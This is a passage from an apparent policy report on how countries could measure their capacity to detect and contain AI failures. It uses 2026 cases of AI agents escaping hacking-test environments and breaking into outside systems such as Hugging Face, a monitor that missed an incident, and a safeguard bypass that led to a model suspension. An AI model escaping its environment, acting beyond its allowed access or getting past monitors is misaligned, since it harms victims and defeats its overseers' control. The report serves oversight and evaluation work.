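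Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They had no definition of adequate resilience and had not collected the same data for other countries, so they could not judge whether Australia's results were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings. Australia's healthcare capacity ranks fifth in the world, but it would still be badly prepared if every country were. A baseline for AI failures would have to be an absolute standard, such as officials being able to reach every affected hospital within a day.

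The trial still found that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of dangerous purchases, its training for attacks, the government's own cybersecurity, and its cyber workforce. Finding gaps like these requires less evidence than any other use of a measure.

Some of the facts most relevant to AI failures appear in the background to the trial but not among its indicators. Gandhi and colleagues found no documented use of AI incident databases by the Australian government. They also report that a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost the country more than A$1 billion, and that Facebook disrupted public health messages in 2021 by blocking Australian news for eight days. Both events show how much Australia depends on foreign technology companies. A later version could include an indicator of this dependence, such as the number of essential services that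 would stop if a single supplier failed.

### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

Gandhi and colleagues considered adding a category for AI systems that act autonomously or escape human control, but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity "remain underdeveloped". Governments know roughly how to respond to cyberattacks after decades of dealing with them, but nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that resists being shut down, so it is harder to say which resources would help. They cite early research on human oversight, the AI systems that developers use internally, and emergency plans for loss of control, and suggest adding the category as this work matures.

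This caution is reasonable, but it leaves out more than the extreme cases. A category for AI failures in general could start with abilities useful under almost any definition, such as knowing who runs a system and having the authority to disconnect it. Researchers could also base indicators on Gruetzemacher's later sequence of steps for responding to a loss of control.

### Indices of readiness to adopt AI

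The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers 195 countries. Its 2025 edition, by Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), has 69 indicators in 14 dimensions, grouped into six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The latest one measures how well it can "harness AI to benefit the public", which includes limiting harm from AI.

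The resilience pillar covers how a government manages the social, economic and environmental challenges of widespread AI use. It also covers monitoring and preparing for new risks to national safety and security, which is the part closest to responding to an AI failure. The pillar's breadth makes its scores hard to interpret. Libya scores 47.61 for resilience but only 2.09 for public sector adoption. Malaysia scores lower for resilience, at 38.33, yet few people would conclude that Libya could handle a failing AI agent better.

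The overall ranking also gives resilience limited influence. *Data Critique*, an analysis on a UCLA website, reports that the 2024 edition used plain averages throughout. The 2025 ranking does not match a plain average of the six pillars. Denmark has the highest resilience score, 90.01, and would rank fifth on a plain average, but it ranks 11th. The pillars in which Denmark is weaker, mainly infrastructure and AI industry development, seem to carry more weight.

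A country's rank can also change for reasons unrelated to the country. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the Philippines ranked 49th and China sixth. Oxford Insights then found incorrect scores in the data and published a new version of the index in January that ranks the Philippines 43rd and China eighth. Iida and colleagues think China should probably rank higher, because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. This lack of visibility would be a bigger problem for an index of emergency response, since governments have good reasons to keep some of their plans secret.

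The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. None of these four areas is specifically about responding to an AI failure. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes a score for how prepared central governments are to use AI, based on a survey they complete themselves. The survey covers oversight bodies and transparency about algorithms, but Germany and the United States have no 2025 scores because they did not take part.

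### Indices of AI governance and safety

The AGILE Index comes from research institutes in Beijing and has funding from a Chinese government science programme. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) score 40 countries on 43 indicators. The index measures both AI development and AI governance because they hold that a country's governance should keep pace with its development.

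Many of the governance indicators are all or nothing. A country gets 100 points for publishing a national AI strategy and none otherwise. All 40 countries have published one, so this indicator can't distinguish between them. A comprehensive AI law earns 100 points once it is in force, and a public draft earns 50. The United States fell from first place to second, behind China, mainly because of its more lenient approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety. Such a change may matter a great deal, but it is weak evidence of how quickly American officials could respond to an AI failure.

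One of the four pillars, "AI Governance Effectiveness", combines public understanding and acceptance of AI, inclusiveness, the openness of data and algorithms, and research on governance. One of the survey questions it uses is whether AI products make people excited. A country's score on this pillar could therefore rise in a year when its safeguards failed.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a safety edition the same team published five months earlier, scores the same number of countries on 12 dimensions, including cybersecurity, safety institutes, laws, research papers, patents and participation in international initiatives. Its cybersecurity score comes from the ITU index, so the score has the same weaknesses as that index.

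In both AGILE indices, a country with more recorded AI incidents gets a lower score. This is a reasonable way to measure the pressure on a government, but it can penalise countries that are good at noticing failures, much as counts of recorded COVID-19 deaths made better-prepared countries look worse. In the 2025 edition, middle-income countries average 72 for governance environment and high-income countries average 71, although the middle-income countries are far behind in laws and other governance instruments. Zeng and colleagues attribute the middle-income countries' higher score to lower exposure to AI risk, but less complete reporting of incidents could explain part of it.

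The safety edition also has a pillar for existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Government planning counts for 60% of the pillar, but every country scores zero on that part because no government had a strategy. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gave to six AI companies. The best grade was a D+. The companies are based in the United States, Britain and China, so only countries where large AI companies have their headquarters can score on this pillar.

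The Global Index on Responsible AI is mainly about human rights. Its second edition covers 135 countries and uses evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Local experts, one hired in each country, collected more than 68,000 data points on laws and policies, civil society work, and the conditions that support responsible AI. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports an average score of about 35 out of 100. The most important change since the first edition is that the index now separates the existence of a policy from evidence that a government has put it into practice.

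### Which indicators concern a response

The table sorts example indicators from each index by the stage of a response they could inform. For the Government AI Readiness Index, it uses the published pillar descriptions.

| Index | Detection | Containment | Recovery | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal Capacity Assessment Framework | Tracking of cyber incidents; surveillance for chemical and biological threats | Coordination of cyber responses; emergency services; security updates | Hospital capacity; medical stockpiles | Income per person; AI literacy |
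| Government AI Readiness Index | Monitoring of new security risks | Preparation for new security risks | None named | Computing power; data; online public services |
| AGILE Index | Recorded AI incidents; impact assessments | AI laws; AI governance bodies | None | AI strategies; enthusiasm for AI; gender balance among researchers |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Recorded AI incidents; AI safety institutes | Safety laws; cybersecurity score | None | Research papers; patents; signatures on declarations |
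| Global Index on Responsible AI | Disclosure of the government's own AI systems | Rules on AI safety and security | None named | AI literacy; local languages; environmental effects |

The indicators fit these categories only loosely. An AI law counts under containment even if it gives nobody the power to stop a system, and an incident count measures how many failures became public but not how soon anyone noticed them. None of these indicators measures how long a country takes to detect a failure, stop it or restore services.

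The indices almost entirely omit recovery. The only clear measures of it are in the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which takes them from health security to cover attacks that injure people. A country could rank first in any of the other four indices even if none of its hospitals could work on paper while their computers were down.

The Global Center on AI Governance measures whether countries require governments to disclose the AI systems they use. It included this indicator so that citizens could find out how public bodies use AI, but disclosure may also be useful in an emergency. A health ministry could use a register of these systems to find out which public hospitals were running a faulty agent. The center reports that only 18% of countries require this disclosure, the lowest figure for any of its indicators.

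The *National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric*, a newer measure from GCSCC, the Oxford centre that developed the CMM, may fill part of the gap. It covers attacks that use AI as well as the security and resilience of AI systems themselves. Because it focuses on cybersecurity, it may be less suited to failures that don't involve an attacker.

### High adoption with little recorded about failures

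A country can score high on AI adoption but low on resilience. In the ranking by Iida and colleagues, the United Arab Emirates scores 97.27 for public sector adoption, second only to Estonia, but its resilience score of 43.15 is lower than that of about 80 other countries. It still ranks 19th overall, ahead of Poland in 24th, even though Poland's six pillar scores have a higher average (73.9 compared with 69.5).

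The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists no AI safety institution, law or technical framework for the UAE. It records that the country signed declarations at the first two AI safety summits, that a company from the UAE signed a set of industry safety commitments, and that 7.7% of the country's AI research papers concern safety, the third-highest share among the 40 countries covered. None of these indicators shows whether hospitals in Dubai could disconnect a faulty AI agent in time.

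The UAE might still respond well. Its centralised government may be able to give orders quickly, and the list may be incomplete or out of date, since it relies on public information from February 2025 or earlier. But when AI runs more of a country's public services, more of them can fail at once, so the lack of evidence matters more for the UAE than for a country that barely uses AI.

### Having an institute and being able to act

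An index that counts strategies and institutes can overstate a country's capacity, because it gives full credit for a policy whether or not the policy is implemented. The Global Center on AI Governance found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a policy was active, and in 45% of cases in the Global South. Among the African countries in its index, the rate was about 66% for policies on labour and skills but only 20% for those on ethics and sustainability.

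Even implementation is weak evidence that a country can respond to an emergency. A budget, a public consultation or a technical standard can count as implementation, but an effective response requires a procedure that works at short notice. Iida and colleagues report a similar gap in sub-Saharan Africa, where 13 countries have promised in their AI strategies to monitor risks but only four have set out a detailed method for assessing them.

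An institution's name can also be misleading. Argentina ranks 13th in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, just above Italy and India. The index lists no safety laws or frameworks for Argentina and no participation in the ten international initiatives it tracks. Much of Argentina's score therefore probably comes from its one listed institution, the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The source for that entry is a government notice about new tools for fighting cybercrime. A police unit that uses AI to investigate crimes may have no role when an AI system fails.

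Even a genuine safety institute may have no authority to make a hospital disconnect a model that its researchers recognise as dangerous. To judge whether an institution could act, an evaluator would need to know what staff and legal powers it has, and whether it has ever used those powers.

### Purpose and validation

Most of these gaps exist because the indices were built for other purposes. A minister can use the Government AI Readiness Index to see whether the country has the data and skills to use AI. A campaigner can use the Global Index on Responsible AI to hold a government to its commitments. Neither use requires data on, for example, how quickly hospitals can switch to paper records when an AI system fails.

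The criticism is fairer when an index's title or description suggests a broader scope. The *Global Index for AI Safety* says that it assesses countries' "preparedness in addressing AI safety challenges", and a reader could reasonably expect that to include what happens after a safeguard fails. The resilience pillar of the Government AI Readiness Index could also mislead someone who saw only its name. The safety index does say, however, that it aims to help countries recognise their own weaknesses rather than label them as models or laggards.

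There seems to be no published test of whether any of these scores predicts how a country handles an AI incident. The makers describe other kinds of checks. The Global Center on AI Governance validated its framework with civil society organisations, which can show whether the framework covers the rights these groups care about. Zeng and colleagues report that countries with higher GDP per person generally score higher on the AGILE Index, which is a reason to control for income in any future test, as the COVID-19 studies did. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how AI indices choose and weight their indicators, but deliberately does not evaluate their results.

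The indices don't always agree, as one would expect given their different purposes. Kyrgyzstan scores 51.64 on the Global Index on Responsible AI, ahead of South Korea with 47.69 and Singapore with 45.21. On the Government AI Readiness Index, South Korea ranks fifth, Singapore seventh and Kyrgyzstan 119th. A developer deciding which of these countries needs stricter safeguards would get opposite answers from the two indices, and neither answer would be based on how well the countries could respond to a failure.

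## Indicators of the ability to detect AI failures

Before a government can respond to an AI failure, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it, and an agency has to understand the report. Suppose developers and users notice 60% of the failures in a country and report half of those, and the responsible agency correctly interprets 70% of the reports. The government then learns of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 of the failures, or 21%. Even if a law made people report every failure they noticed, the government would learn of only 42%.

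Each step also takes time, so an evaluator could measure both the delay and the share of failures that get through.

| Step | Delay | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | From onset to the developer's discovery | Test failures that the developer's monitoring catches |
| An outsider notices | From onset to the first outside alarm | Incidents that someone other than the developer finds first |
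| Someone reports | From discovery to the report | Publicly known incidents that the agency heard about before the press did |
| An agency understands | From the report to a verified assessment | Reports that the agency's own technical staff can verify |

The incidents of 2026 supply enough dates to try some of these measures out.

### Five break-ins during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In four other incidents, Anthropic's Claude models also broke into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. Both companies had turned off some safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are better evidence of how developers monitor their own test systems than of how a hospital would notice a faulty AI agent.

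| Incident (all 2026) | Onset | Discovery | Discovered by | Public disclosure | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 16 July; 20 July | Hugging Face; then OpenAI | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | Law enforcement by 16 July; White House by 23 July |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed incidents | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | Anthropic | 30 July | |
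| Anthropic's fourth disclosed incident | January | August | Anthropic | 9 September | |

The blank cells are in the column that matters most for a government's response. On 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its answers to his questions did not name any government agency it had informed. The same day, he told Anthropic that it had not said whether it had disclosed such events to any government body.

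Hugging Face was the first to notice the OpenAI agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it detected the break-in that week and had reported it to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. In a list of such incidents compiled for Reuters, Mehraj and Jayaprakash write that the FBI was told before OpenAI detected the activity. A government therefore knew about the attack before the developer did, but nobody confirmed that it was an AI developer's failure until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. Three days later, The National (2026) still could not establish whether OpenAI had notified federal agencies, although Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that the president's technology adviser had been briefed on the company's disclosure. An index should record when a government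 learned what kind of event it was facing, because officials who think a criminal gang is responsible won't contact an AI developer.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw some of the agents' unexpected behaviour around 26 May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, engineers took the affected system offline and added protections, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The break-in began four days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' behaviour was. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, so an index that recorded only whether a developer had one would have missed the failure. A better indicator is how long an alert takes to reach someone who understands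 it and has the authority to stop the test.

The length of the delay also depends on what counts as onset. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after the break-in began, but some agents had already reached the internet without permission by 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. The nine-day figure applies if onset means the start of damage, but the 55-day figure is more useful for preventing damage. Researchers would have to choose a definition before they saw the results, or developers could argue for whichever date made them look faster.

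Anthropic did not look for such incidents until after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after the announcement, and found three incidents by the next day. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. In one incident, a public software registry automatically removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model had published it, which stopped part of the failure but didn't lead anyone to the model.

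The quick search also missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many from outside its hacking tests, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Outsiders were the first to discover only one of the five incidents. A high share could mean either that outsiders are vigilant or that developers are careless, so this figure is hard to interpret alone. The discoveries also weren't independent, since Hugging Face's alarm helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. One victim with good monitoring may therefore have led to the discovery of all five incidents, which suggests that prompt public disclosure improves detection at other companies.

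The table probably understates typical delays, because it can include only failures that someone has found. An index compiled on 1 July 2026 would have contained none of these incidents, even though several had already happened. More may emerge. In September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted that Reuters had linked OpenAI to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. Researchers would need to keep revising the figures for past years, and a rise in the average delay might only mean that someone had searched old records.

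### What a reporting deadline measures

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who has to report | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
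| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Companies that supply the systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | When the company becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Their developers | "Without undue delay" | No fixed point |

The difference between New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and California's 15-day deadline matters less when discovery is slow. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that California's 15 days run from discovery. Anthropic's fourth incident took roughly seven months, or about 210 days, to come to light. If the Californian law had applied, a report could have arrived about 225 days after onset and still been on time. A 72-hour deadline would have reduced the wait to about 213 days, or by about 5%. If a developer misses an incident because it never checks its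 records, the reporting period does not begin.

The laws also leave out many incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought that the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents, arguably did not meet all of these conditions. An official from California's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local). A country that copied New York's law could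 therefore get full marks for its reporting deadline without having the right to a report of a similar event.

The EU's definition of a serious incident also focuses on harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious property damage. But under a voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, developers should also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

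Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers obey these laws. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant committee of the California assembly, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. From 2027 the emergency services office has to produce an anonymised annual summary. If it shows no reports, readers won't know whether there were no reportable incidents, developers missed them, or developers chose not to report them. Confidentiality will probably make developers more candid, though, because competitors can't read their reports.

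A better indicator would be the percentage of publicly known incidents that the agency knew about before they became public. If 20 incidents became public in a year and the agency had heard of 12 of them beforehand, its score would be 60%. The agency could publish this figure without revealing any company's report. The score would credit a government for information from any source, including victims. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, both developers and members of the public can use California's reporting portal. Public access could matter more than the deadline in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim knew about the incident first.

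### What an outside auditor could add

An auditor can look for failures that the developer has missed, which reporting deadlines do not require anyone to do. In December 2026, six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the controls should ensure that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes the 2026 break-ins. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An index that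 counted hired auditors could therefore give all six companies full marks on 1 January, before the auditors had examined any tests.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident, but they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Casar complained that this excluded the warning signs in May and that the investigators had only six days of supervised access. Mission Local reported that the investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Preparing the records led Anthropic to discover the fourth incident before the investigation was complete.

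An evaluator could record what period an auditor may examine, how many days of access the auditor gets, and whether the auditor can publish without the company's approval. The number of failures that auditors find would be a poor indicator, because finding none could mean either that the company was careful or that the audit was superficial. Planting simulated failures would distinguish these two cases. If an auditor inserted records of 20 simulated failures and the company's monitoring flagged 14, the detection rate would be 70%, regardless of how many real failures occurred.

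Anthropic ran a similar test with real cases, applying its new monitoring tools to records of the first three incidents. The tools that monitor a model while it works reliably caught the dangerous behaviour. Another tool, which checks the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed one incident because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as a simulation. Such tests are limited because a company can tune its monitoring to catch the failures it already knows about, so an auditor would have to keep changing the planted failures.

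### Why the better detector looks worse

Suppose two countries each have 100 AI incidents in a year. The first detects 20 and the second detects 80. In a table of recorded incidents, the second country appears to have four times as many failures, although it is four times as good at finding them. Similarly, if the first country improves its monitoring and detects 40 incidents the next year, its record will look twice as bad.

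COVID-19 death counts had the same distortion, but epidemiologists could partly correct for it by using excess deaths. AI incidents have no equivalent measure, and many would look like ordinary software faults or human mistakes unless someone investigated.

A count of detected AI incidents cannot measure a country's ability to detect them without an estimate of how many occurred. The indicator should be the share of incidents detected. A country that detects 20% of its incidents is worse at detection than one that detects 80%, even if it detects more incidents in total.

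### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many of the fish already have a mark. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and it can also be applied to two lists of incidents:

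N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents on each list, m is the number that appear on both, and N is the estimated total. If one list has 60 incidents and another has 50, with 15 in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 15 = 200. Together the lists contain 95 different incidents, which is about 48% of the estimated total and leaves about 105 undetected.

With only 15 matches, the estimate is imprecise. A standard 95% range is roughly 130 to 260 incidents, so the lists could include anywhere from 37% to 73% of all incidents. This range is too wide to rank two similar countries, but it could show that a country was failing to detect a large share of its incidents.

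The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails for the two best-known lists of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts submissions from anyone, but most of its evidence consists of news articles. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches the news automatically. Because both rely on news coverage, they are likely to include the same widely reported incidents and miss the same unreported ones.

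This makes the estimate too low. Suppose 200 incidents occur but newspapers cover only 75 of them. The first list includes 60 of the 75, and the second independently includes 50. Since the second list has two-thirds of the covered incidents, it should include about 40 of the 60 on the first. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 40 = 75, which is the number of incidents in the news and excludes the other 125. The two lists together contain 70 different incidents, so the country would appear to have detected 93% of incidents (70 of 75) when the true figure is 35% (70 of 200).

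Anthropic's incidents are an example of what news-based databases can't capture. Before the company searched its records, the victims it later reached didn't know about the break-ins, so they could not have told a journalist. Comparing these databases with each other would not have revealed that the incidents were missing.

Other errors push the estimate up. Two lists may describe the same incident so differently that researchers fail to match the entries. If they missed 5 of the 15 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 200 to 300. The databases also define incidents differently, and the OECD monitor includes hazards that might have led to harm. Researchers would therefore have to remove entries that only one list was meant to cover. These errors won't necessarily cancel out the bias from news coverage.

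Comparing the two databases is therefore a weak way to estimate a country's detection rate. It would be better to compare one of them with a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as confidential reports to a regulator or hospitals' own records of software faults. Outsiders can't read those reports, but the regulator could match them with a public database and publish only the estimate. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its research priorities. If countries recorded such incidents in the same format, matching would be easier.

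Britain has been slow to build such a source. According to UKAuthority, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found that the government's technology department lacked a central, current picture of AI incidents. The report recommended starting with failures in the government's own AI systems, then finding the most worrying gaps in what regulators collect, and possibly creating a pilot database. The first step is the easiest because a government can require its own departments to report without passing a new law.

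### Who can understand a report

An agency can't make much use of an incident report if it can't tell from the report whether the failure was serious. Arnold and Llerena say that existing state laws require little more than the date of an incident and a brief summary. An official would also want details such as how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed and whether it is still going on. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that after the Hugging Face break-in, policymakers had to rely on what the companies chose to tell them.

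Even investigators with full access to the records may have too many to review quickly. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days. The safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An agency could face the same problem, so one simple indicator is whether it has a model ready that won't block this kind of work.

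The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office are the government bodies most likely to verify a report about an advanced model. Published figures from 2024 and 2025 suggest large differences in their resources. AISI had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI's predecessor, and CAISI can also draw on its parent standards agency. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, but that figure includes people who promote the use of AI or work on other parts of the law.

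These totals are a poor measure of how quickly any of the three could check a report, since most of their staff have other work. A more useful figure would be the number of specialists an agency could assign to a report within 24 hours on any day of the week, since the attack on Hugging Face took place largely over a weekend. An evaluator could test this by sending the agency a realistic set of records without warning and timing its assessment. Some of the records should describe harmless behaviour, because otherwise an agency that treats everything as an emergency would get a perfect score.

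AISI and CAISI test models through voluntary agreements with developers. The EU AI Office can legally demand documents and evaluate a model itself, although a legal request may take longer than asking a cooperative company. Neither kind of access automatically includes the power to stop a system.

Testing models can itself reveal failures. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute was using a version without the usual cyber safeguards, so it had much more access than ordinary customers get. In this case, a government body made the report instead of receiving it.

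A laboratory test would probably not reveal that an AI agent was corrupting records in a particular group of hospitals. To detect this, a government needs to know where people are using AI. AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* describes a team that maps the use of advanced AI across sectors and gives the government risk assessments. Such mapping is a newer form of information capacity. A simple indicator of it would be the share of hospitals whose AI systems the health ministry could list within a day.

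Most countries have no frontier developers to question, so they depend on reports that go to other governments. California's law allows officials to pass reports to the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU AI Act permits exchanging confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. An evaluator could count a country's agreements of this kind and measure how long a test message takes to reach the right ministry.

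For the hospital failure, the first warning would more likely come from a nurse or technician who noticed errors in patient records. An evaluator could ask technicians at a sample of hospitals whom they would call, then dial those numbers at night to see how many people answer.

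## Indicators of the ability to contain AI failures

Suppose a health ministry learns that an AI agent is corrupting patient records. To stop it, an official needs the legal authority to order it offline. The developer, a cloud company or the hospitals then need a technical means of carrying out the order, such as cancelling the passwords the agent uses. If the developer or its servers are abroad, another government may have to cooperate. The hospitals also have to be able to cope without the agent, or officials will hesitate to give the order.

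The usual measures of legal capacity concern contracts and property, so they miss almost all of a country's legal ability to contain AI failures. Good courts can even delay containment, since a developer can ask a judge to suspend a containment order. That right is a valuable protection against abuse, but a rule of law score doesn't measure how a country balances this protection against speed.

### The order that switched off two models

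The best evidence on how quickly a government can withdraw a frontier model comes from the United States. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the weaknesses exposed by the bypass were minor.

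Anthropic complied quickly, and within hours Claude's landing page listed one of the models as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Anthropic could not cut off all access itself, because other companies also sell access to its models. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". An evaluator should therefore measure response time until the last reseller has complied.

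The order also had a much wider effect than its wording required. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company argued that it had no choice but to disable the models for everyone, so American customers lost access too (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*), after Anthropic had added a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to exploit the model (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

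The US government published neither its export controls letter to Anthropic nor the letter's legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that officials most likely relied on the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. An evaluator who had searched American AI laws the day before the letter would probably have missed this power.

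The case is weaker evidence that the United States could stop the hospital failure. The order was legally based on foreign access to the models, so an American hospital could have kept running them if Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality. Anthropic also obeyed an order it disagreed with, and it could still withdraw the models because it had not published their parameters.

### Who may restrict a model

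The EU has the most explicit powers over AI models. Under the current text of *Article 93* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under *Article 92*, on the same site, it can first evaluate the model, including its source code. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

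These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. On 11 September, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

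The European Commission usually holds a dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure, which could take too long in an emergency. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore adds a faster route, which has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has broken the AI Act. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, but the regulation sets no such period before an interim order.

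This route requires a breach of the law, but a developer could obey every rule and still release a faulty update. It may also be open to legal challenge. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, objected to the draft because it said the AI Act allows interim measures only against AI systems, not the models underneath them, and providers would have no right to be heard. It added that such orders could be unworkable for open-source models. The Commission kept the power in the final text. If a court agreed with CCIA Europe, the EU would lose its fastest tool, so an index should not give this power full credit yet.

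Staffing may matter as much as law. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities, which would handle many failures in deployed products, were often not ready either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact.

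Britain's powers apply to online services and national emergencies rather than to AI models. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block a service that breaks the Online Safety Act. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including by disrupting health services. Ministers did not use these powers even during COVID-19.

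China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, let regulators order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend its service if it refuses or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies take technical measures against it, such as blocking.

| Jurisdiction | Who may act | Ground | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
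| United States | Commerce Department | National security, through export controls | Hours in June 2026 | Limited, because Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary judicial review |
| EU | European Commission | Necessity, or an urgent risk plus an apparent breach for interim measures | No fixed time | EU courts; the order stands unless judges suspend it |
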